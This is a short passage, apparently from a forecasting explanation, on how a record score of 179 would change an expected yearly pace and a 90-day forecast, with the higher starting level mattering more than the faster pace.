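A score of 179 would raise the expected pace from about 18 to 22 points a year, which would add only 0.8 points to a forecast for the following 90 days. The higher starting level would add much more, because the record would be 5.6 points above the current one.
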